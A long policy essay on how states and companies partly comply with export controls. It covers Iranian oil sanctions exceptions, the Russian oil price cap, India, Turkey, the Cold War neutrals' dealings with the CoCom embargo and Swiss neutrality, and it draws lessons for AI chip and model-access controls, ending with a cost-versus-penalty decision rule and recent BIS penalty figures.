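The Congressional Research Service compiled these figures from press reports and warns that some buyers hid purchases, so the numbers in the last column may be too low.

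Buyers also had reasons to stay in the scheme. An exception covered all of a country's banks and any business with Iran's central bank, not only oil payments. From February 2013, buyers had to pay into accounts in their own countries, which largely forced Iran to spend the money on those countries' exports. The sanctions on oil payments applied only while the administration found that other producers could supply enough oil, and buyers found replacements in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Nigeria, Angola and Iraq.

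Obama suspended the requirement in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran, and Iranian exports soon returned to their old level. After Trump left the deal, the US reimposed the sanctions on November 5, 2018, with exceptions for China, India, Italy, Greece, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. Italy and Greece received exceptions even though the EU had just extended its blocking statute to the renewed sanctions. Argus Media's *US issues 8 waivers for Iran crude buyers* explains that officials would judge later cuts against a lower baseline than the first half of 2018, when Iran raised its exports in anticipation of the sanctions, but had not yet said how large the cuts had to be.

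After one round of exceptions, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on April 22, 2019, in *Decision on Imports of Iranian Oil*, that the United States would grant no more, and the existing ones expired on May 2. The administration wanted to bring Iran's exports to zero and thought the oil market could bear it. Buyers therefore lost their exceptions whether or not they had cut their purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended* (2019) reported that Chinese officials were defiant, Turkey's leaders talked of continuing to buy, and Indian officials said they would find other suppliers. By November, India and Turkey had both stopped buying. China kept buying, and in April 2026 the United States was still sanctioning Chinese refiners, including Hengli, over Iranian oil.

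### Russia: a limit on price

Russia exports far more oil than Iran did, and the G7 governments wanted to reduce its income without taking that oil off the market. In September 2022 they agreed to ban services for shipping Russian oil, such as insurance, unless the buyer paid no more than a set price. UNN's *EU lowers price cap on Russian oil* describes this design. The cap binds the companies that provide these services. An Indian refiner that pays more breaks no Indian law, but it has to find a tanker and an insurer outside the participating countries. So it can take part in the scheme for one cargo and not for the next.

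The first price cap on Russian crude, set in late 2022, was $60 a barrel. In September 2025 the EU lowered its own cap to $47.60 and began resetting it to 15 percent below the average market price of Russian crude. In January 2026 the European Commission (2026) averaged the daily prices at Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports over 22 weeks, got $51.90, and set the new cap at $44.10. The G7 cap stayed at $60 (Investor.bg, *ЕС свали тавана на руския петрол до 44 долара за барел*).

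The formula suited the EU while prices were falling, but then the Iran war and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz pushed prices up. According to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026), the July review would have raised the cap to as much as $58. S&P Global reported that the EU instead froze it at $44.10 for another year and paused the formula.

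The cap is now far below the market price. Russia's main export grade, Urals, averaged $101.70 in October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *India Becomes Second-Largest Buyer Of Russian Fossil Fuels In October*. A seller that can get $100 elsewhere has little reason to accept $44 to get European insurance. Yet Wickenden (2026), in the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries still carried 37 percent of Russia's seaborne oil that month. Sanctioned tankers in Russia's "shadow fleet" carried 60 percent. Some of the 37 percent was refined products, which have their own caps, but it is hard to see how most of the crude could have been sold within the cap. Satellites can track a tanker, but the price of its cargo appears only in private contracts,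 and service providers have to judge for themselves whether that price is true.

Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuel exports in October, the most since the price cap began in December 2022. A cap could still be useful if it were stricter. Wickenden estimates that a $30 cap on crude, with lower caps on oil products and full enforcement, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter in October.

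### India and American pressure

Before it invaded Ukraine, Russia supplied about 2 percent or less of India's crude imports. By the financial year 2025–26, it supplied nearly a third. The discount on Russian oil explains most of the increase. In September 2026, Russia's Urals crude sold for $23 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. India was buying 1.82 million barrels a day, so the discount came to about $42 million a day.

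The price cap tolerated India's purchases of Russian oil, but in August 2025 Trump put an extra 25 percent duty on Indian goods because of them. He removed it in February 2026. *Modifying Duties To Address Threats to the United States* (Trump, 2026) gave as one reason that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil "directly or indirectly". The order set no schedule or interim amounts. Under it, the Commerce Secretary was to monitor whether India resumed imports, and other officials were to recommend a response if it did. Two weeks later the White House ended the duties Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including those under the Russia order, and so lost the tool that had produced the pledge.

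India's imports of Russian crude peaked at 2.6 million barrels a day that June. Outlook India's *Iran War Oil Crisis Explained* (2026) links the year's record purchases by India and China to the Iran war and a US sanctions waiver. India probably could not have kept its pledge once the war cut supplies from the Gulf. Under the Iranian scheme, buyers were asked to cut their imports by a fifth every six months, with allowance for a tight market. Those terms are easier to meet than an undated promise to stop importing.

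Congress then tried a system closer to the Iranian one. The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which Trump signed on September 18, 2026, provides for tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from the five largest importers of Russian crude or gas. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) explains that the US Trade Representative must redo the ranking every 180 days. A country can get a lower rate by taking "significant steps" to cut its purchases, a phrase the act doesn't define.

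Ranking countries by their purchases weakens the incentive to cut them. India could halve its 1.8 million barrels a day and still be the second-largest buyer of seaborne Russian crude, behind China at 1.2 million. The ranking also depends on who does the counting. Senate aides told Gardner and Zengerle of Reuters that the top five crude buyers were China, India, Slovakia, Hungary and Azerbaijan. Ship trackers replace the last three with Italy, Turkey and the Netherlands, presumably because they leave out pipeline deliveries and may include Kazakh oil shipped from Russian ports.

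Hindustan Times' *Indian refiners de-risked in advance, Trump's Russia sanctions waiver a ‘temporary’ relief* reports that Indian refiners cut Russian imports by a third from the July peak while the bill was still going through Congress, and paid more for the replacements. On October 16, just before the enforcement deadline, Trump waived the tariffs and sanctions for all the major buyers, according to Business Standard's *India to keep Russian oil imports near current levels after Trump waiver*. A week earlier his administration had allowed imports of Russian diesel into the United States, which made punishing India awkward. The waiver can be withdrawn, so the threat of tariffs and sanctions remains useful in trade talks.

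India's October purchases of Russian fossil fuels were worth €6.4 billion, the highest monthly figure since at least January 2022, even though it bought substantially less crude than in July. Under the Obama administration's measure, the total paid, India's purchases would have counted as an increase.

### Exemptions inside the EU

The EU bans its members from buying seaborne Russian crude, but exempts oil that reaches Hungary and Slovakia through the Druzhba pipeline. The exemption is easy to police, because a pipeline has a fixed route and known customers. Unlike the Iranian exceptions, it does not require the two countries to cut their purchases at regular intervals. Both could still face tariffs under the American law for purchases that the EU permits.

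EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, so a single government can hold out for an exemption. In July 2026, the last obstacle to the EU's 21st package of sanctions on Russia was removed when Greece won an exception allowing a Greek shipping company to keep carrying Russian gas from the Arctic, according to Tu.no's *EU låser oljepristaket i ny sanksjonspakke mot Russland*. The EU also dropped a proposed ban on Russian fish after Portugal and France objected.

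Exceptions can also be so broad that a measure has little effect. In 2026 the EU banned short-term contracts for Russian liquefied natural gas but left longer contracts in place and did not limit how much gas could arrive. Wickenden found that imports over the next six months were only 1.2 percent lower than a year earlier, because member states largely redistributed the cargoes among themselves.

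### Turkey: limits on transit and pressure on banks

Turkey's government says it follows only UN sanctions, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. But in March 2023, under American and European pressure, Turkey stopped allowing foreign goods under Western sanctions to pass through its territory to Russia. Turkish exporters could still sell to Russia, and their sales there rose from just under $6 billion in 2021 to nearly $11 billion in 2023.

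On December 22, 2023, President Biden authorized the Treasury to act against foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could close their correspondent accounts, through which foreign banks move dollars, or freeze their American assets. The order required nothing of the Turkish government. Turkish banks became much more cautious, delaying or refusing payments even for some goods that were not under sanctions. Turkey's exports to Russia were more than a third lower in January 2024 than a year earlier. For the whole year they fell by roughly a fifth, to about $8.5 billion.

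Other things affect trade, but the timing strongly suggests that the banks caused most of the early drop. They were partly overcomplying, since a bank earns only a small fee on a payment but would lose its dollar business if it misjudged one. Turkey had behaved similarly over Iran, when its leaders insisted on their right to buy oil that its refiners soon stopped buying. This pattern lets the government keep its public position while companies adjust to American rules. They have adjusted only in part, however. Turkey still bought €1.1 billion of Russian fossil fuels in October 2026, and a Turkish refinery sent two of the twelve cargoes that reached the EU that month from refineries using Russian crude.

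### Whether AI controls could work the same way

Chips can be counted about as easily as barrels of oil, and BIS already measures them by total processing performance (TPP) in its volume cap on H200 sales and its threshold for overseas data centers. It could offer Malaysia, for example, an exception like the one for buyers of Iranian oil. Malaysian operators would get easier licensing as long as they reduced the computing power they rent to Chinese companies by a set share every 180 days. But oil imports appear in customs statistics and satellites can track tankers, while Malaysia's trade ministry did not know in November which operators had Chinese customers. The scheme would first need a reporting law like the one Malaysia plans for 2027.

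An AI chip rule modeled on the Iranian oil rule would also have to limit computing power in use instead of purchases. Oil is used up, so a country that buys less has less, but chips last for years. If a country imported 100,000 chips in six months and then cut its imports by 18 percent every half-year, as the Iranian rule required, it would have bought about 304,000 chips after two years, and its total would still be growing. Buyers can also stockpile before the counting starts, as Iran's customers did in early 2018 and Chinese memory makers have done with lithography machines.

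BIS could borrow the EU's automatic formula and set its chip threshold at a fixed share of the best American chip's performance. Exporters would know what to expect, and BIS would not have to rewrite the rule after each new Nvidia design. But chips improve almost every year, so the threshold would keep rising until it allowed chips as powerful as those the United States once refused to sell. The EU paused its formula the first time it would have raised the limit, and American officials would probably do the same.

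Named exceptions carry over to AI more easily. The exemptions for Mythos partners and for G42 work much like the one for Druzhba oil, because officials can check a short list of recipients. But an exception for a model's weights would be close to irreversible, so the review has to come before the transfer. When the United States ended the Iranian exceptions in 2019, buyers could stop ordering oil. If it ended an exception for weights, the recipient would still have the file, could easily copy it, and might already have passed it on. A rule that allowed half as many copies would achieve little, since a single copy is enough to run the model.

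Access to a model that stays on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it switched off Fable within hours. The developer can also count accounts and requests. Cutting purchases of Iranian oil reliably cut Iran's income because each barrel brought in a similar amount of money, but requests to a model vary much more in what they give the customer. A customer could halve its use and still obtain the one piece of attack code officials were worried about, so checking who the customer is and what the model will answer would do more than a quota.

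## What neutrality allows and how neutral states have practiced it

Buyers of Iranian and Russian oil took part in sanctions on the sanctioning governments' terms, while other states have tried to set their own terms by declaring themselves neutral. In law, neutrality governs what a state may do while other states are at war. In politics it can mean almost any refusal to take sides, and governments that resist an export control in peacetime rely on this looser meaning. Sweden, Switzerland and Finland relied on it around 1950, when the United States was organizing an embargo against the communist bloc, and Austria declared itself neutral in 1955. All four eventually helped enforce part of the embargo.

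### Neutrality as law and as policy

Governments codified the law of neutrality at The Hague in October 1907. It now forms part of customary international law, which binds states even if they have signed no treaty. FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry's account, lists a neutral state's main duties:

- to take no part in the war;
- to give neither side military support, such as weapons from state-owned stocks;
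- to keep both sides from using its territory;
- to treat both sides equally with regard to private exports of military equipment.

In return, the states at war must respect its territory.

The duty of equal treatment is narrow. Under the 1907 convention on land warfare, a neutral state need not stop its companies from selling arms to an army at war, but if it restricts such sales, it must restrict them for both sides. The convention also lets a neutral state leave telegraph and telephone cables open to both armies, but if private owners restrict their use, the state must make sure they do so impartially.

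No treaty settles whether a rented AI cluster is more like a weapon or a cable. If it is like a weapon, a private operator could serve one army and refuse the other, while a state-owned cluster could serve neither. If it is like a cable, even a state-owned cluster could serve both armies, and a private operator could not serve only one.

None of these duties applies to the current AI controls, because the law of neutrality covers only armed conflicts between states, and the United States and China are not at war. A government that calls itself neutral toward American chip controls is therefore as free as any other to adopt or refuse them. The United States may then refuse to sell it chips, since the law does not require any state to supply another. Even in wartime, the duties that the FDFA lists do not cover economic sanctions, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality initiative* (2026)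 describes adopting sanctions as compatible with neutrality.

Neutrality policy, by contrast, is whatever a neutral state does voluntarily to convince others that it would stay out of a war. This includes its decisions about peacetime trade. A government can reasonably argue that joining one bloc's embargo would make the other bloc doubt its neutrality, but other governments can decide how much weight to give that argument. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not treat neutral states consistently. It put Switzerland and Austria in the middle tier with Singapore, under a cap on advanced chips, and put Ireland, which is also neutral, among the close allies.

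### Why the embargo needed the neutrals

The United States imposed strict controls on its own trade with communist states in 1948. It then persuaded the European members of NATO, except Iceland, to set up CoCom at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950. The committee worked in secret and kept three lists: goods that members would not sell to the East, goods they would sell only in limited amounts, and goods whose sales they would monitor.

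Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom. Both had come through the Second World War with their factories intact and could make many of the goods that CoCom's members had agreed to withhold from the East. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) explains that CoCom's European members did not want to give up exports that the East could buy elsewhere. Swiss and Swedish sales therefore weakened the case for keeping an item on the embargo list, which did more damage than the value of the sales suggested. The United States had strong leverage over both countries because they depended on American technology and raw materials.

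### Sweden's assurances

Sweden's solution came largely from Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior official who later became secretary-general of the United Nations. As Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson recount in Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005), he proposed that Sweden widen its definition of contraband, whose export it already controlled, to include the embargoed goods. A law of December 1949 made this change, which let Sweden follow the embargo in practice without accepting it in principle. American officials told the Swedes that their system worked better than those of many CoCom members.

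This method also blocked exports to the West. When Sweden reclassified equipment that the Americans believed was helping the Soviet atomic bomb program, the steelmaker Sandviken could no longer export it to Western buyers.

The United States still treated Sweden as an outsider. From April 1950 it withheld or delayed export licenses for Swedish buyers, and after the Korean War began that summer it gave Swedish orders lower priority. In October Sweden agreed to prevent the re-export of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union.

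The Swedish foreign ministry thought the ball-bearing maker SKF had conceded too much to the embargo. About a quarter of SKF's exports went to Eastern Europe, and the company estimated that 90 percent of those were embargoed types. American officials said that SKF bearings had turned up in Soviet tanks in Korea. SKF replied that the bearings could equally have come from the United States, which had sold them to the Soviet Union before the embargo. But the company had negotiated over the same kind of trade during the Second World War and was determined to avoid being blacklisted. It offered to give up all embargoed sales except those it had already accepted orders for, while CoCom's members were still discussing whether to ban such bearings. Polish buyers whom SKF turned away got their bearings from NATO countries.

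On June 15, 1951, Hammarskjöld and the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, reached an unofficial agreement. Sweden gave a general assurance that American strategic goods would not be re-exported to the East from its territory. It also agreed to avoid exporting its own listed goods "if possible" and to keep the embassy informed. Sweden still declined to join CoCom or to cancel its 1946 trade agreement with the Soviet Union, which ran until 1952.

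The Swedish government hid its agreement to these arrangements from the customers they affected. According to Jensen-Eriksen, it told companies to refuse Eastern orders for listed goods unless it had approved the sale, and to blame the refusals on a lack of production capacity or raw materials.

Staying outside CoCom did not clearly give Sweden more freedom than membership would have. Denmark, a member, could argue over the control lists and join other small states in blocking American proposals. Sweden had no vote and had to keep proving that it could be trusted.

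Sweden gained access to weapons technology. In 1952 the United States agreed to sell it military equipment on condition that it did not re-export any without permission. American guided missiles followed at the end of the decade. Sweden built about 90 percent of its own military equipment and presented this as proof of its independence, but Stenlås and Nilsson show that the most advanced of this equipment relied on American, British and French technology.

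### Switzerland and the meaning of normal trade

Trade with Eastern Europe made up less than 5 percent of Switzerland's total in 1951, but the Swiss government defended it stubbornly. The trade was evidence that Switzerland treated both blocs alike, and it helped Switzerland collect compensation for Swiss property that communist governments had nationalized. Poland, for example, owed 53.5 million francs under a 1949 agreement. Switzerland was to collect this by withholding 3 percent of its payments for most Polish imports and 6 to 18 percent of its payments for Polish coal, so the compensation depended on continued trade.

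In March 1951 the Swiss cabinet approved a confidential memorandum on trade with the two blocs, reproduced in Dodis (1951), the edition of Swiss diplomatic documents. The cabinet conceded that Switzerland, as a neutral, should not profit from the blocs' restrictions by expanding its trade with either. But it claimed the right to keep trading with every country in the traditional volume and mix of goods, a principle known as *courant normal*, and said it would never treat one side's embargo as binding on Swiss exports. A draft had proposed requiring export licenses for the groups of goods on the allied embargo lists, but ministers changed the wording to "critical" goods.

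Switzerland was much more willing to stop goods from passing through its territory. Under a system it extended in January 1951, a Swiss importer could get an official certificate by promising to import the goods directly and not to re-export them unprocessed. American or British licensing officers could then demand the certificate before letting a shipment leave.

Officials also intervened informally. That January, 100 tons of copper belonging to a Basel company, Metallbodio, was passing through Rotterdam on its way from Japan to Czechoslovakia. The Netherlands belonged to CoCom but had no legal power to stop the shipment. Swiss officials put the company in touch with the American legation by telephone. Metallbodio, apparently afraid of an American blacklist, got out of its contract and brought the copper to Switzerland.

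These measures satisfied the British and French but not the Americans, who wanted Switzerland to limit exports of its own products as well. In April 1951 the United States blocked 40 Swiss import requests. A draft by the Special Committee on East–West Trade, *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, shows that American officials planned to license almost no embargoed goods for Switzerland until it replied to their demands. The Swiss government then invited an American delegation to Bern, partly to avoid seeming to act only under pressure.

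Harold Linder of the State Department arrived in early July and negotiated with Jean Hotz, the head of the Swiss commerce division. Patterson (1951), *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State*, is a telegram containing Linder's account. The Swiss offered to limit new orders for embargoed goods to the 1949–50 average of about $5 million a year, but would also complete existing contracts. Those contracts were worth about $6 million in 1951 alone, so exports could have reached $11 million that year, more than double the supposedly normal level. The quotas also included $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds.

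The Swiss had also left out part of the embargo list, which they said they had never officially received. Linder reports in Patterson's next telegram that he told them he could not buy a horse after examining only one end. He wanted no quotas at all, and the Swiss said an embargo was "impossible" for a neutral. When their business representative asked what would happen to pending American export licenses, Linder replied that he could not recommend approving them. His delegation thought the Swiss were shaken and a practical solution had become possible.

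The two sides reached an oral "gentlemen's agreement" later that month. Switzerland reduced its exports of the most sensitive goods from normal trade to "essential" trade (*courant essentiel*), and Linder accepted a prohibition with justified exceptions instead of a complete one. The scale of the Swiss concession shows best in dollars:

| Swiss exports of embargoed goods to the East | $ million a year |
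|---|---|
| Average, 1947–48 | about 3 |
| Average, 1949–50, which the Swiss called normal | about 5 |
| Possible total for 1951 under the Swiss proposal | about 11 |
| Allowance in the first year of the agreement | about 1.9 |
| Amount that exporters used | about 1 |

The last two figures are converted from Swiss francs at the official rate of about 4.37 to the dollar. The comparison is rough because the first three figures omit part of the embargo list and the last two may omit deliveries under old contracts.

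Swiss exporters used even less of their allowance for the second list, the goods that CoCom members could sell in limited amounts. They used 9.7 million of 65 million francs. Klaus Ammann, whose chapter in Eloranta and Ojala gives these figures, concludes that the embargo did little to reduce Swiss trade with the East. He attributes the low trade to the difficulty of dealing with planned economies and to better opportunities in the West. The unused quotas support his explanation, but they don't show how many exporters stayed away for fear of American retaliation, which Jensen-Eriksen counts among the causes.

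Switzerland ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had shortened its lists, but kept restrictions of its own. The Soviet Union complained that these restrictions were too strict.

### Finland and Austria

Finland had less freedom to help the West openly, because it shared a long border with the Soviet Union and had to deliver war reparations there until 1952. It made no agreement with the United States, even an unofficial one. But Finnish officials and industrialists worked closely with the American diplomats who administered the embargo, and an American committee in Helsinki screened shipments to the country. Finland stopped the re-export of Western strategic goods but refused to stop selling its own, including tankers and copper.

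The refusal protected profitable trade, since communist countries bought a fifth to a quarter of Finland's exports in the early Cold War. Finland also had its own reason to keep Western parts out of goods for the Soviet market, because it paid for those parts in dollars or other hard currency while the Soviet Union paid in rubles that Finland could not convert. CoCom removed many of the disputed Finnish products from its lists in 1954 and 1958, so by the end of the decade Finnish sales no longer did much harm to the embargo.

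American, British, French and Soviet forces occupied Austria until 1955. In 1948, Austria and the United States set up a system to keep strategic goods from reaching communist countries, and some Austrian officials helped the Americans and British informally and in secret. In December 1955, two months after the last occupation troops left, Austria liberalized its trade and lost the means to monitor imports and exports closely.

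CoCom's members controlled their exports to Finland and Austria to stop strategic goods from reaching the communist bloc through them, but much less strictly than they controlled exports to the bloc itself. The two countries could buy what they needed for normal peacetime use, though rarely munitions. British officials feared that strict controls would weaken the Austrian economy, and Western governments worried that hardship would help local communists or push either country toward the Soviet bloc.

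Finland later found a discreet way to limit technology sales. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how, in the 1970s and 1980s, Finnish companies needed permission to export to the Soviet Union and the central bank handled the payments. Finland presented these controls as a way to meet its trade quotas and ensure that exports contained enough Finnish work, but officials could also use them to stop goods on CoCom's lists without saying so. By 1981 Finland had become the fifth-largest seller of high technology to the Soviet Union while keeping its access to Western technology. However, Finland's security police reported in 1979 that substantial amounts of embargoed technology were still reaching the Soviet Union through the country.

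### Pressure and shared interest

The neutrals gave in partly because the United States could withhold goods they needed, but they also had reasons of their own to cooperate. An official at the British Foreign Office thought that the Swiss were protecting their trade with the West but were also "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". Most owners and managers of Finnish companies were strongly anti-communist and paid for campaigns against communism at home. By cooperating with American controls, they could get supplies and show that they belonged to the West. Ireland had so little trade with the East that its politicians could prove their opposition to communism by limiting it further without losing much.

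The neutrals also bargained separately, never as a group, although Sweden and Switzerland consulted each other and Danish and Norwegian officials told the Swedes what CoCom was discussing. Sweden even reported to CoCom its own strategic exports to Finland. Neutral governments may have thought a bloc of neutrals was a contradiction in terms. But in the 1970s, neutral and non-aligned states gained influence by working together in the talks that led to the Helsinki accords on European security.

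### Whether the neutrals gave way

Jensen-Eriksen treats the embargo as a test of the neutral states' neutrality and finds it "clear that they failed". In the *Introduction* to a book on the neutrals' trade with Eastern Europe, Enderle-Burcel, Franaszek and colleagues put more weight on how these states made the Iron Curtain more permeable, calling them "path-breakers".

Trade figures seem to support the second view. During the Korean War the neutrals supplied about half of the goods that non-communist countries sold to communist Europe, and at the end of the decade they still supplied nearly 40 percent. But a share can rise without any growth in sales. Suppose that the neutrals sold 25 units to the East and CoCom's members sold 75. If the members' sales then fell by two-thirds while the neutrals' stayed the same, the neutral share would double to 50 percent. Swiss trade with the East actually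 fell, from 8.5 percent of total Swiss trade in 1947 to 3.5 percent in 1953.

The embargo also targeted specific goods, so total trade is a poor measure of resistance to it. Sweden and Switzerland could sell the East large amounts of paper or cheese without American objections, but they conceded most of what the United States wanted on strategic goods. Finland, the main exception, kept selling its own products until CoCom stopped objecting to many of them. Enderle-Burcel and colleagues doubt that the United States put strong pressure on Finland. That view fits the sales of tankers and copper better than it fits the close monitoring of re-exports.

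Jensen-Eriksen is therefore right about the central demand, at least for Sweden and Switzerland. But "failed" is a harsh word, because these governments' first aim was to stay out of the next war without losing essential supplies, and they achieved it. They kept their formal independence because the Americans cared about which goods crossed the border, while Sweden in particular was concerned with how its promises looked. Jensen-Eriksen also notes that the Soviet Union continued to doubt the neutrals' intentions, so the secrecy probably did more to protect the policy at home than in Moscow. Still, Communist governments seem to have found it less threatening to buy from small neutral countries than from other capitalist states.

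### Switzerland from Rhodesia to the 2026 vote

Switzerland used *courant normal* again in the 1960s, when the UN imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain. Switzerland was not a UN member and said the sanctions did not bind it, but it held imports from Rhodesia at their earlier level. It took part in the UN's economic sanctions against Iraq in 1990 and joined the UN in 2002. A Swiss law from 2002 lets the government apply sanctions adopted by the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's most important trading partners.

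Swiss law permits but does not require the government to adopt its trading partners' sanctions. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland did not adopt the EU's sanctions, but it took measures to stop people from using Switzerland to get around them. For example, Swiss banks could not open new business relationships with people on the EU's list, but only had to report existing ones. Switzerland was again allowing existing business while refusing to profit from other countries' restrictions.

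On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Swiss government abandoned that approach and adopted the EU's sanctions. It has since adopted most later ones, according to the Swiss Federal Council. The law of neutrality had not changed between 2014 and 2022, but the government had changed its judgment of what neutrality policy required. It still applied the legal duty of equal treatment to weapons, and refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

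Russia did not accept the distinction between neutrality law and neutrality policy. In August 2022 it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. A state can therefore meet all its legal duties and still lose the trust that its neutrality policy is meant to earn.

Swiss opponents of the change collected signatures for a constitutional amendment that would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on states at war unless the UN had adopted them. Measures against circumvention would have remained legal. In effect, this would have written the 2014 approach into the constitution. The amendment would also have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or an attack was being prepared.

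The government argued that such cooperation needs preparation before a crisis. Simon Plüss, an official responsible for export controls, warned that European countries might stop buying Swiss defense equipment if Switzerland became less cooperative. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said that neutrality "does not require an automatic response" and that the government should continue to decide on sanctions case by case.

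On September 27, 2026, 70.15 percent of voters rejected the amendment. Because the amendment covered both sanctions and military cooperation, the result doesn't show how many voters supported the sanctions on Russia. The government remains free to adopt, limit or decline the next set of sanctions. The amendment would not have affected most American chip controls, because it concerned sanctions on states at war, and China is not at war.

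### What carries over to AI

The easiest concession for neutral states to make, and the easiest to copy, is a promise not to take over business that others have given up. Switzerland made this promise, which answered the complaint that it was profiting from its neighbors' restraint. A host state could likewise tell its data centers not to accept customers whom American cloud companies have just refused. It would not have to expel existing customers, and it could tell China so.

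Holding Chinese customers at a normal level is harder, because a host state would first have to choose a baseline. Suppose a country's data centers hold the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, Chinese companies rent 20,000 of them, and total capacity doubles every year. After two years, freezing the number of chips would leave Chinese customers with 5 percent of capacity, while freezing their share would give them 80,000 chips. China could call a freeze on the number discriminatory, and the United States would probably reject a freeze on the share. The choice of year would matter too, since many Chinese companies began renting abroad only after the controls started. Linder made the same objection when the Swiss proposed 1949–50 as the baseline.

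Malaysia now makes a distinction similar to the one Finland made between Western goods and its own. It requires a permit to re-export American AI chips but does not stop Chinese companies from using them inside the country. States with their own AI products would find the distinction harder to defend than Finland did, because under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims jurisdiction over chips made anywhere with American tools. It did not claim jurisdiction over Finnish tankers on the basis of the tools used to build them.

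Finland also shows the value of controls that serve an ordinary domestic purpose. A state that makes every large data center report its customers, perhaps to plan its electricity supply, learns what it needs to answer an American request without having passed a law about China. It should be more careful about copying Sweden's practice of giving customers false reasons. A Chinese company that sues over a canceled contract may learn the real reason in court, and having given a false one would make the supplier look worse.

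The Cold War neutrals also had a simpler choice than many host states have now. Switzerland did 94 percent of its trade with capitalist countries, so it had far more to fear from Washington than from Moscow. By contrast, China is the largest trading partner of both Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore therefore has practical reasons for its policy of telling Washington and Beijing the same thing.

Companies have less room for neutrality than states. The Hague duties of neutrality fall on governments, and an American lab must obey American law. A lab in a neutral country can still depend on American chips, as Sweden's arms makers depended on American technology. Such a lab could treat everyone equally by publishing its models, as Swiss universities did with Apertus in 2025, but it could not later withdraw them from one side.

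A lab that keeps its models private can apply the same limits to every customer, for example by refusing to write attack code for anyone. This resembles Sweden's contraband law, which met an American demand about certain goods by banning their export to everyone. This approach works when a control concerns what the model does, but it cannot satisfy one based on who the customer is, such as the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which covered foreign nationals even if they asked only harmless questions.

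The November 2026 rule on data centers poses the same problem for host states, because it counts only the computing power that companies from China and a few other countries use. Malaysia could treat all customers equally by limiting each to about 750 H100s, but it would then lose its American tenants as well.

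## What decides whether partial compliance lasts

A state or company that obeys part of an export control has to keep deciding whether the rest is worth refusing. A simple rule describes the choice. The actor declines an obligation when:

cost of obeying > chance of a response × loss the response would bring

The response could be a fine, a refused license or the end of all American supply.

The numbers in this example are invented. An actor faces three obligations. Reporting its customers would cost it 2, checking who owns them would cost 5, and turning away its Chinese customers would cost 20. It expects a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 20 for each obligation it refuses, so the expected penalty is 4 each. It therefore reports its customers and refuses the other two.

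The issuing state then replaces the penalties on those two obligations with a single threat. If the actor declines either, it may lose all access to American chips and models, which is worth 100 to it. The actor puts the chance of this at 0.3, so its expected loss is 30. Declining both would save only 25, so it obeys all three obligations. Later it finds substitutes for some of what it buys, and access is now worth only 60. The expected loss falls to 18, less than the 25 it would save, and the actor declines both obligations again.

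| Situation | Saved by declining both | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | 25 | 8 | decline |
| Threat to access worth 100 | 25 | 30 | obey |
| Threat to access worth 60 | 25 | 18 | decline |

The threat works only while access is worth more than about 83 (25 divided by 0.3). One refusal triggers it, so an actor that refuses the demand costing 20 gains nothing by still obeying the one costing 5. The issuing state could do better by dropping its most expensive demand. Refusing the ownership checks alone would save 5 against an expected loss of 18, so even the less dependent actor would carry them out. Partial compliance would then last because both sides had settled for it.

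The rule doesn't account for the possibility that China will punish an actor for complying, which makes compliance less attractive. It also leaves out the harm the issuing state does to itself when it cuts off a supplier it needs, which makes its threat less believable. Nobody knows the actual values, though there is some evidence on each.

### How large the penalties are

A criminal violation of the US Export Administration Regulations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and prison time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, the agency can also impose an administrative penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The value of the sale therefore sets the limit for any transaction above about $187,000. The $374,474 figure is the 2025 amount, which still applies because a government shutdown stopped publication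 of the inflation figure needed to adjust it, as Baker McKenzie explains.

BIS has used very different parts of that range in recent cases involving chips and chipmaking:

| Company | Settlement | Value of the transactions | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte (Germany) | January 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Applied Materials (US) | February 2026 | about $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
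| Bosch (Germany) | June 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

Exyte reported itself, and Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) puts Exyte's maximum penalty at more than $5 million. Bosch's case concerned sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026). Bosch cooperated, and Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that it was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. The largest case of 2025 came in July, when the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures.

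Whether the fine is 50 or 200 percent of a sale's value matters a great deal under the decision rule. Suppose a sale earns a profit of 30 percent, again an invented figure. A fine of twice the sale's value outweighs that profit if the chance of paying it is above 15 percent, while a fine of half the value does so only if the chance is above 60 percent. The discount still makes sense for BIS because it gives companies a reason to report violations that BIS might never have found.

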